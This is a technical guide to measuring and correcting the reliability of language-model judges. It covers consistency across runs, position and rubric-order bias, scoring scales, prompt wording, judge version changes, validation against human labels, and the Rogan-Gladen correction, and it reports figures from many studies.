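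Setting the temperature to zero almost eliminated the variation in Gemini's scores and clearly reduced it for the two GPT models. The two Claude models barely became more consistent, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more. Average scores hardly changed for any model. An operator would have had to test each family to learn how much temperature zero improved its consistency.

A low average variation in scores can also hide a serious problem. At temperature 1, Gemini gave most answers the same accuracy score every time but alternated between 0 and 1 on a few questions. Those questions matter more than the average if a company uses the score to decide whether a customer sees an answer. Lau also found that some replies broke the required format, so the program reading them recorded wrong scores. Unless the operator counts these errors separately, they look like inconsistency in the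 judge.

Lau argues that a judge that is always wrong is more useful than one that is sometimes wrong, because users can learn to disregard it. This is true only if somebody has checked the verdicts and found them wrong. Without that check, consistent errors are harder to notice than inconsistent ones.

### A preregistered audit

The most alarming figures come from *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026). Zhu and Zhang wanted to study whether a judge can tell from a partly finished solution whether it will end in the right answer. They decided beforehand how consistent the judge had to be, but it failed to meet that standard in two tests, and they never reached their original question. Their records list 52,988 attempted requests, but the main results rest on only 31 groups of solutions in the first test and 100 repeated requests in the second.

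In the first test, a Qwen model at temperature zero estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked the four by these estimates, repeated part of the work within the same run, and compared the rankings. The median rank correlation (where 1 means an identical order) was 0.40, below the 0.90 they had required.

The median change in the probabilities was only 0.007, well within the limit of 0.03. But in a typical group, the two closest solutions differed by about 0.0000000003, and 12 of 32 groups contained exact ties. In 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was usually nothing meaningful to rank. The 0.40 therefore measures how a judge orders near-identical items, and is little evidence of how often it would reverse itself on a good answer and a bad one.

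More repeats wouldn't have helped. Zhu and Zhang simulated replacing each estimate with up to 500 yes-or-no samples, which would have taken 748,000 calls. The rankings never met the standard in 500 simulations.

In the second test, the judge ranked ten solutions at once. A day later, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 identical requests again and measured the agreement in three ways:

| What had to match | Agreement |
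|---|---|
| The complete order of all ten | 78% |
| The solution in first place | 95% |
| The order of each pair of solutions | 98.6% |

They had required 99% on the first measure. Ten solutions form 45 pairs, and swapping two neighbours is enough to change the complete order. An operator who needs only the winner should measure agreement on the winner, but must decide this beforehand, because choosing among the three figures after seeing them could make the same judge look unusable or nearly perfect.

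Zhu and Zhang first blamed the failure on overnight changes, but when they repeated the requests five times a day on two days, the complete rankings matched 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% between days. A second round over five days gave almost the same result, although one day was noticeably less consistent than the others. An operator can therefore measure most of this noise in an afternoon, and waiting for another day won't fix it.

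Models from four providers did about as badly. Their complete rankings matched from 74% of the time for Mistral Small to 88% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. An open model that the researchers ran themselves, using vLLM's batch-invariant mode, reached 98.7% on a quiet server but only 89% on a busy one, excluding malformed replies.

Zhu and Zhang suggest that operators who need a complete ranking combine several rankings into one. In their simulation, two independently built combined rankings matched exactly 94% of the time when each used three rankings, and 98% of the time when each used five. These figures are probably too high if a few near-tied solutions account for most of the swaps, for the same reason that three votes fall short of 94.7%.

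Their most useful advice is to measure the judge's noise before setting a standard for it. They had set theirs at 99% without a trial, though one would have been cheap. The 100 repeated requests that ended the second test cost about 0.30 yuan, or four US cents.

### Why the studies disagree

Published results range from near-perfect consistency to a correlation of 0.40, mostly because the tasks differ. Judges are more consistent when one verdict is clearly better than when the options are close. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's judges were less consistent on questions that the workers had mostly answered correctly, where they had to choose among several good answers. When the same judges had the correct answer in the prompt and only had to output "correct" or "incorrect", omega rose to about 0.99.

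A judge's measured consistency also depends on the number of possible verdicts. A slightly inconsistent judge will rarely change a pass to a fail, will more often change a 7 to an 8, and will change a ranking of ten items even more often. Temperature also affects measured consistency, as Yagubyan's results show, and so does the choice among the three ways of counting agreement. Two published figures are comparable only if all of these match, so an operator can't apply a judge's published flip rate to a different task.

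### Are stronger judges steadier?

The best evidence comes from Norman and colleagues, who ran 17 judges three to five times each on the same items at temperature zero. The table lists seven of these judges in order of their ability on JudgeBench and shows Krippendorff's alpha between each judge's runs, where 1 means complete consistency.

| Judge | Kappa with correct labels, JudgeBench | Alpha between runs, JudgeBench | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench |
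|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.841 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| GLM-5 | 0.596 | 0.840 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.372 | 0.868 | 0.889 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.289 | 0.979 | 0.992 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.283 | 0.892 | 0.954 |

Qwen 3 8B, one of the weakest judges, repeated its own judgments most reliably on both benchmarks. It also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position, and a judge with that bias can easily repeat itself without weighing the answers well.

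Across all 17 judges, the rank correlation between ability and consistency is about 0.37 on JudgeBench and 0.02 on MT-Bench. Leaving out Qwen 3 8B raises the JudgeBench correlation to 0.62, but this is weak evidence because the judge was excluded after its result was known. Plausibly, ability makes a judge more consistent when there is an error to find, because a judge that finds it will keep giving the same verdict, but not when the choice is a matter of preference and a strong judge may find merit in both answers.

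Other studies are no more decisive. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found that, of their three judges, those ranked higher on a public leaderboard were less consistent, but three judges are too few to establish a trade-off between rank and consistency. Yagubyan's newer judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was more consistent than GPT-4o-mini when scoring answers but less consistent when comparing them at temperature zero, so which judge is more consistent can depend on the format.

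Norman and colleagues also turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum wherever the model allowed it, so their figures may not carry over to judges that always reason, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Three runs over 200 of the operator's own items are a better guide to these judges than any published figure. The runs would cost about $16 at the Opus 5.5 price, or about $32 with Fable 5.2.

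## Answer order, wording, scale and model version

Extra votes make a judge's result more stable, but they can't remove an error that pushes every vote the same way, such as the preference for one position that Norman and colleagues found in Qwen 3 8B. To find such an error, an operator has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the answer order or prompt wording, and see whether the verdict changes.

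### The swap test

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual check is a swap test, in which the judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order. An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times; otherwise the pair counts as a tie.

Suppose a judge compares workers X and Y on 100 questions and has to choose one answer each time (the numbers are invented):

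| Judge's choice across the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X both times | 42 |
| Y both times | 28 |
| Whichever answer came second | 24 |
| Whichever answer came first | 6 |

The judge picks the same answer in both orders for 70 pairs. If the operator had always put X first, X would have won 42 + 6 = 48 of the 100 comparisons and lost to Y, whereas always putting X second would have given it 42 + 24 = 66 wins. The swap test gives X 42 wins, Y 28 wins and 30 ties, so X scores 57% if a tie counts as half a win.

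Some of the 30 disagreements may come from random flips rather than position bias. But random flips should favour both positions about equally, so a split of 24 to 6 suggests a real preference for the second answer. Repeating one of the orders shows how many disagreements to expect from chance alone.

A swap test doubles the number of calls. Choosing the order at random for each pair avoids the extra calls and stops the bias from favouring one worker on average, but it doesn't reveal which verdicts depended on the order. Keeping one fixed order is the worst choice. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) ran small tournaments between answers to the same question, and the answer listed earlier always came first in the prompt. The listing order was almost unrelated to quality, so with four answers, each should have won about 25% of the time. But Nvidia's Nemotron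 3 Nano picked the first-listed answer in 67.5% of tournaments, and DeepSeek V4 Flash picked the last-listed in 44.6%.

### How strong the bias is

Better judges usually have less position bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the order of the answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs. This changed 32.0% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only 11.7% to 14.7% for the much stronger MiniMax M2 models. Across eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the share of changed verdicts was −0.957. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a judge that picks different answers in the two orders must be wrong in one of them.

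Judges also differ in ways that their general ability doesn't predict. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three judges compare news summaries in both orders at temperature zero. Their model of a verdict is

log-odds of choosing the first answer = 2(θ + β)

where θ is the judge's preference for that answer's content and β is its preference for the first position. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of θ but not of β, so adding the log-odds from the two orders leaves 4β. The estimates of β were −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. If two summaries were equally good, the formula implies that Haiku would choose the second in 99% of its verdicts other than ties, GPT-4o-mini in 76% and DeepSeek in 55%. DeepSeek's estimate was too close to zero to establish any bias.

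The direction of the bias can change with the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary here, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* it gave most of its votes to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. An operator therefore can't correct an evaluation by subtracting a bias published for a different one.

Gondara and colleagues also asked judges to compare an answer with an identical copy of itself, so any verdict except a tie had to come from the position. This exposed a severe bias in Nemotron, which declared a tie in only 42.3% of 4,000 comparisons and otherwise heavily favoured the first copy. But the test can miss a mild bias. DeepSeek V4 Flash declared a tie in 95.8% of comparisons and Qwen3.5-9B in 99.6%, yet in swap tests with 500 candidate answers, both leaned towards the second position by about a third of a point on a scale from −2 to 2.

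### Order within a rubric

The order of the scores in a rubric can bias a pointwise judge, even though the prompt contains only one answer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated a rubric's five score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost none.

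Changing the order of the descriptions changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores.

Shuffling the rubric can correct this bias, but repeating it in the same order doesn't. When GPT-OSS-20B scored summaries, averaging ten scores from rotated rubrics gave a correlation with human ratings 0.083 higher than averaging ten from a fixed rubric. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the gain from ten. Judges with little bias gained less, and sometimes nothing measurable.

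### Whether preferences form a ranking

A judge can pass every swap test and still contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, from December 2025, tests for both kinds of inconsistency without human labels. It has six answers to each of 650 questions. They form 15 pairs, and the judge compares each pair in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. The paper defines two measures:

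- Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of the 15 pairs on which the two orders give different results. A tie in one order and a preference in the other also counts as a difference.
- Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

If the circular preference above stays the same when the answer order is swapped, its IPI is zero. Its TOV is still 2, because the judge's verdict on one pair would have to change in both orders to remove the cycle.

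In the easy version of the test, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they were much closer in quality.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 |
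| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.5 |

Every judge became much less consistent when the answers were close. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 judges and Llama 3.1 8B one of the least, but the small Qwen3-4B did better than GPT-5 Chat. The human figures come from only 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders, so the figures include disagreement between people and are not a fair measure of whether one person would be more consistent than a model.

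TOV adds little to a swap test. If a pair fails the swap test, at least one of its two verdicts has to change, so TOV can't be lower than 15 × IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard questions, that minimum is 15 × 0.25 = 3.75, out of a TOV of 4.08. For Llama it is 8.6 out of 8.9. Circular preferences and similar contradictions account for the small remainder.

Temperature made almost no difference to the IPI of two Qwen3 judges. The paper estimates that a single verdict differs from the judge's usual one at most 3% of the time, so random flips could account for at most about 6 points of any IPI. They could explain most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7.2% on easy questions, but only a small part of its 25.0% on hard ones.

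Judges with a lower IPI tend to be more accurate. Across the 13 judges, the rank correlation between IPI and error rate was 0.80 on LLMBar's adversarial questions and 0.89 on RewardBench 2, both of which have correct labels. A swap test can therefore screen out poor candidates before the operator pays for labels. But it can't replace the labels, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would score a perfect zero on both consistency measures.

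### The scoring scale

In Li and colleagues' January 2026 study of grading scales, people and six judges scored the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average judge score.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
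| ToxiGen (toxic text) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, though it was the worst overall, and the 0–100 scale did best on STS-B. With only 25 items from each benchmark, many of these differences could be due to chance. The kind of task clearly matters more than the scale, so 0–5 is a reasonable default but won't fix a judge that is bad at the task.

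Scores from different scales aren't interchangeable either. Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation was about 0.95 for toxic text but only 0.74 on MT-Bench, where it ranged from 0.868 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.479 for Mistral 7B. The judges ran at temperature 1, so some of the disagreement is random variation, but halving a score out of 10 doesn't reliably give the score the judge would have chosen out of 5.

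An earlier study, *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024), found larger problems when the scales differed in kind. It tested GPT-3.5 and four open models with 7 billion parameters. Scores from 1 to 5 matched scores from 1 to 10 better than they matched a five-point scale in words, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Yes-or-no verdicts matched the 1–10 scores poorly on all four criteria. GPT-3.5 had the highest MT-Bench score, but Mistral 7B was generally more consistent across scales. The useful lesson from these long-outdated judges is that an operator who changes from scores to pass/fail has to start a new series.

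A longer scale gives less extra detail than it seems to. Gondara and colleagues calculate how many equally used levels a scale is worth:

effective levels = 1 / (chance that two random answers get the same score)

When DeepSeek V4 Flash scored answers from 0 to 100 with greedy decoding, two random answers had the same score 14.3% of the time, as they would on a scale with 7 equally used levels (1/0.143). For the other two judges, the equivalent was 8 and 10 levels. The judges used at most 37 of the 101 possible scores, and most of the scores they gave were multiples of five. A 1–5 scale was equivalent to 3 to 4 equally used levels.

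Pass/fail verdicts are a poor way to choose the best of several answers. With these judges, pass/fail scoring left a tie for first place on 77% or 78% of prompts, compared with 40% to 47% on the 0–100 scale. Pass/fail verdicts can still be good for estimating how often a worker succeeds, because ties do no harm there. Probability-weighted scores would break most of the ties on any of these scales.

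### The wording of the prompt

Rewording a prompt can change a judge's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. To measure this effect, the operator has to allow for verdicts that flip at random. If a judge gives the same verdict on 95% of items when the prompt is repeated and on 90% when it is reworded, the rewording accounts for only 5 of the 10 points of disagreement.

*JudgeSense* (2026) used this method with 25 judges and 880 items. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale and by no more than 0.057 on the other three.

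*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found low agreement between reworded prompts. On average, people rated pairs of these prompts 76 out of 100 for asking for the same evaluation, so some rewordings may have changed the task slightly. The paper found no feature of the wording, such as how the prompt describes the judge's role, that consistently made different judges agree more, so there is no known safe template to copy.

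Other changes have little effect on verdicts. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a large Qwen3.5 judge classified the same conversations twice. The second prompt used a different output format and required reasoning before the verdict. The verdict stayed the same on 275 of 299 conversations, or 92%. Different judges agreed with Qwen on only 77% to 90%, so changing the model mattered more than changing the prompt.

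An operator can write three versions of the prompt and run each on a few hundred answers before the main evaluation. If the higher-scoring worker changes with the version, the difference between the workers is too small to report as a win. The operator should choose the final wording by how well its scores agree with human labels, never by which worker it favours.

### When the judge model changes

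Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether newer judges are stricter, as many teams assume. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations, and how much of the top 30% of proposals changed.

| Upgrade | Change in average score | Share of top 30% that changed |
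|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B to Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.11 stricter (not significant) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The judges ran at a temperature of 0.6, so part of the top 30% would have changed even without an upgrade. Compared with repeat runs of the same version, the upgrades added 12 percentage points of change for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

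The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects instead of scoring, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the scoring prompt partly restored the spread of its scores, raising the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53, but made no difference to the old version. An operator may therefore have to rewrite a prompt after an upgrade, even if it worked well before.

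Gemma's scores changed little on average, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. It also separated flawed proposals from sound ones much better than the old version did, so the upgrade was probably an improvement. But no fixed adjustment could convert the old scores into new ones.

Providers also change the models behind their interfaces. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the same proposals, and for 33% of the proposals, only one of the two versions judged that the threshold was met.

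A newer judge isn't always more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, and found no significant gain between successive releases on any dataset. In contrast, moving from Qwen3-1.7B to the larger Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%.

An operator may not know that the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled answers into the stream that the judge scores. Because these answers never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge, not the product. Li simulated an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method correctly attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs.

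Li's method uses a statistical test that stays valid however often the operator checks it. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li ran an ordinary test after each new score, it raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

### Replacing a judge

The operator needs to prepare for a replacement long before it happens, because the provider may withdraw the old model:

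1. With every verdict, store the exact model version, the full prompt, the rubric version, the scale, the order of the answers and the settings. Store the rule for reading the reply as well, including what it does when it finds no verdict.
2. Keep the workers' answers, so that another judge can score them later.
3. Before the switch, run the old and new judges on the same items, twice each. Include some clearly good answers, some clearly bad ones and a random sample of ordinary ones.
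4. Check that the new judge still tells answers apart. If more than half of its scores are identical, or it barely separates good answers from bad ones, don't use it with that prompt.
5. Compare the two judges' rankings. If they agree with each other less than each agrees with itself, either score all the old answers again with the new judge or keep the old judge.
6. If only the general level of the scores has moved, fit a conversion on some of the shared items and test it on the rest.

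Steps 4 to 6 follow Zhang and Yang's test, which takes about 200 calls, or roughly $5 at the Opus 5.5 price. Its thresholds are only a starting point, because Zhang and Yang settled them after seeing much of their data. Step 3 uses a random sample because hand-picked items can mislead. On Zhang and Yang's selected proposals, Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter and GPT-5.5 looked 0.45 stricter, but on the wider set the differences were 0.11 and 0.73. For GPT-5.5, a conversion fitted on the selected proposals reduced disagreement about the threshold from 33% to 19%, which is still too much for decisions about single answers.

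Unless both judges score some of the same answers, the operator can't tell a better worker from a more lenient judge. In an invented example, the old judge passed 82% of one worker's answers in September, and the new judge passes 86% of its successor's in October. The successor looks four points better, but if the new judge passes 87% of the September answers, the successor is one point worse by the same standard. If the old judge is no longer available, the operator can still rescore the stored September answers with the new one. If nobody kept those answers, the two series should be plotted separately, with the change of judge marked between them.

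## Checking a judge against people and correcting its errors

To find out whether a judge is right, the operator has to compare its verdicts with those of people who know the subject, because repeated calls and swap tests don't show this.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small open judges scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

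| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge agreed with people less. Disagreement among the people can't explain this, because the average correlation between two of them was 0.967, which is unusually high. The two judges also agreed with each other (0.531) more than either did with people, so comparing them with each other would have been falsely reassuring. Llama's correlation with people was 0.592 on factual questions but only 0.026 in mathematics. The worker was a tiny version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so these figures don't predict how a current judge would do with a current worker.

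Qwen 3 8B was the most self-consistent judge that Norman and colleagues tested, and also the most biased by position. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as self-consistent, at 0.988, but it was also biased. When it judged every pair in both orders, the first answer's share of wins was 12.5 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. For Qwen, the difference was 19 points.

The same study shows how much better judges look when measured by raw agreement. On MT-Bench, its judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of items, but their kappas were 34 to 41 points lower. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't account for all of it. With three possible verdicts and a one-in-three chance of guessing right, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77, not the 0.51 of their best judge. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because the raw figure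 leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them. An operator should calculate both figures on the same items.

### Agreement about workers and about single answers

Judges can agree on which workers are better while disagreeing about individual answers. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 workers on 100 writing tasks. Each judge scored every response at 11 settings of its own temperature, from 0 to 1, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

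When the researchers averaged each worker's scores, the judges ranked the 32 workers almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On single responses, the average correlation between two judges was only 0.72. The intraclass correlation was slightly lower, at 0.67, because some judges were stricter than others. Song and colleagues report that temperature made little difference to agreement on single responses, although in one of their comparisons agreement fell from 0.70 at temperature 0 to 0.52 at temperature 1.

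Averaging explains much of the difference between 0.99 and 0.72. If two judges typically differ by 2 points on one response, and the differences are random, their averages over 100 responses will typically differ by about 0.2 points. The workers' averages ranged from 1.22 to 7.77 out of 10, so an error of 0.2 hardly affects the overall ranking. But the workers in third, fourth and fifth place averaged 6.72, 6.69 and 6.62, and the same error could easily reorder them.

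The judges agreed least about the best workers. At temperature zero, the correlation averaged 0.81 for models not trained to follow instructions and 0.76 for reasoning models, but was 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring worker. Song and colleagues think that judges rely on surface qualities such as formatting and a confident tone, which separate bad writing from decent writing but not good from excellent. The correlation may also be lower partly because good responses get similar scores.

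In one example of a shared blind spot, the judges gave high scores to a pitch deck for a Chinese tutoring company, and none mentioned that China had banned for-profit school tutoring in 2021. When they had to write down relevant knowledge and their own rubric first, GPT-5.1 gave the deck 3.7 and Claude gave it 6.5, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

Much of the agreement also came from the rubric. When each judge wrote its own, the average correlation for two workers was 0.24. Giving the judges the same five headings, such as content and style, raised it to 0.62. A rubric is meant to make raters apply the same standard, though Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the usual consensus is shallow. The study had no human scores, so it can't show whether the judges were right when they agreed.

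The validation should match the judge's intended use. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends deciding whether the result will be about single responses, groups of responses or whole systems before choosing a judge. A high correlation between average scores does not justify letting a judge decide which individual replies a customer sees.

### Collecting the human labels

The basic procedure has five steps:

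1. Draw a random sample of each worker's answers from real use.
2. Have at least two qualified people label every answer, without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels.
3. Measure how well those people agree with one another.
4. Have them settle their disagreements, and use the result as the truth.
5. Run the judge exactly as in the real evaluation, and count its mistakes on good and bad answers separately.

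How well a judge agrees with people depends on which people provide the labels. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human labels from 20 datasets. On graded scales, every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts, possibly because non-experts and models both respond to surface features, while experts apply stricter standards. If so, non-expert labels make a judge look better than it is. The models tested are now old, but this risk remains.

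Agreement between people shows how well a judge could reasonably do. On one set of safety labels for chatbot conversations, GPT-4o had a kappa of −0.24, worse than chance. But a single person's labels agreed with the group's at only 0.27, so the judge had hardly any common standard to match. When people disagree that much, the operator should rewrite the rubric before blaming the judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends publishing this level of human agreement with an interval.

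It also recommends reporting how well a trivial predictor does. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the judge had to agree with hand-checked labels at least 90% of the time, and it reached 96%. But answering "real" every time would have scored 88%, a difference of four citations, which could be chance. On a better test that included 73 fabricated citations, the judge scored 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for the trivial predictor, and caught 78% of the fabrications. One person made all the labels, so the paper could not measure agreement between people as a ceiling for the judge.

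*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) adds two rules. The operator should tune the judge's prompt on answers outside the validation sample and collect at least 30 human labels for each condition in the evaluation. Thirty is a bare minimum, because if a worker gets a quarter of its answers wrong, 30 labels will include only about seven or eight bad answers.

Paying one worker to label 200 answers twice would cost $300 at the $0.75 per label used earlier, and a doctor or lawyer would cost much more. Norman and colleagues offer a cheaper minimum, which requires kappa, a swap test, at least three runs and two public benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness. A judge whose agreement between runs exceeds 0.95 must also have a position bias below 10 percentage points.

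This is a good way to reject bad judges, but it can't show how the rest will do on the operator's task. GPT-OSS-120B ranked 12th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but third on RewardBench.

### Sensitivity and specificity

The rates called p and q earlier are usually known as sensitivity, the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails. In the invented table used earlier to explain kappa, the judge passed 72 of 80 good answers and failed 12 of 20 bad ones. Its sensitivity was 0.90 and its specificity 0.60. (Papers that look for defects often treat a bad answer as the "positive" case, which swaps the two terms.)

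As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns, a high overall accuracy can hide a poor specificity. A better summary is Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and, like kappa, 0 for one that passes every answer. The judge in the table has a J of 0.50.

Both rates can differ between workers, so the operator has to measure them separately for each one.

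### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The earlier formula gave a judge's observed pass rate from the worker's true rate of good answers, the sensitivity and the specificity. Solved for the true rate, it becomes

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and provides confidence intervals and code.

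The correction can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, the judge is equally good at recognising both workers' good answers, but it misses twice as large a share of worker A's bad ones:

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 75% | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Calculation | 0.55 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.85 |
| True rate | 73.3% | 75.3% |

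Worker A has a higher raw score than worker B, although B is better. Out of 1,000 answers from each, the judge wrongly passes about 53 of A's and 25 of B's.

In practice, the operator has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample. Suppose people label 200 answers from each worker and the judge scores another 10,000 from each. About 53 of A's labelled answers will be bad, so the judge's specificity on A's answers has a margin of error of 11 percentage points. The corrected difference between the workers is 2 points with a margin of 6.6, so the correction has removed a false lead for A but hasn't shown that B is better.

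Prediction-powered inference would reduce the margin from 8.6 points with the labels alone to 5.2 points. It usually makes better use of the same labels, within the factor-two limit explained earlier.

Real corrections can be just as uncertain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the results for two experimental conditions separately, and the interval for their difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. If a judge makes no mistakes on a small sample of good answers, the formula sets its sensitivity to exactly 1, so the study also allowed for errors that the sample might have missed.

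The formula fails when a judge finds no defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checking the work of AI agents that handle transactions flagged no defects in one batch, but people confirmed 23. With an observed defect rate of zero, the formula gives a true rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates. Only people reading a sample of the passed items could have found the problem.

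### Reusing one calibration for several workers

Labelling answers from every worker is expensive, so an operator may want to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and use the same figures for all of them. But this can't correct a ranking. If both workers have the same figures, the specificity terms cancel when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other:

corrected difference = observed difference / J

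As long as J is above zero, dividing by it makes the difference larger but never changes its direction. Using A's figures for both workers in the example gives 73.3% for A and 72.0% for B, so A still leads. The correction only improves the estimates of how good each worker is, and only if the judge treats both workers alike.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed how much error a shared calibration can cause. The workers, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, read each worker's reasoning without the final letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

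| Subject | True difference | Raw verdicts | Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | Prediction-powered, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.7 |

In biology, the judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the raw verdicts favoured the wrong worker. The shared calibration then more than doubled this error, giving an interval from −49.3 to −19.4 that excluded the true value.

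Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left the estimate very uncertain. The judge's J for Gemma in biology was only 0.094, and dividing by such a small number magnifies sampling error. The resulting interval, from −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference did better because it relied mostly on the human labels, but its biology interval, from 9.0 to 19.5, still missed the true difference of 4.8. The labelled third probably happened to contain questions that suited Gemma.

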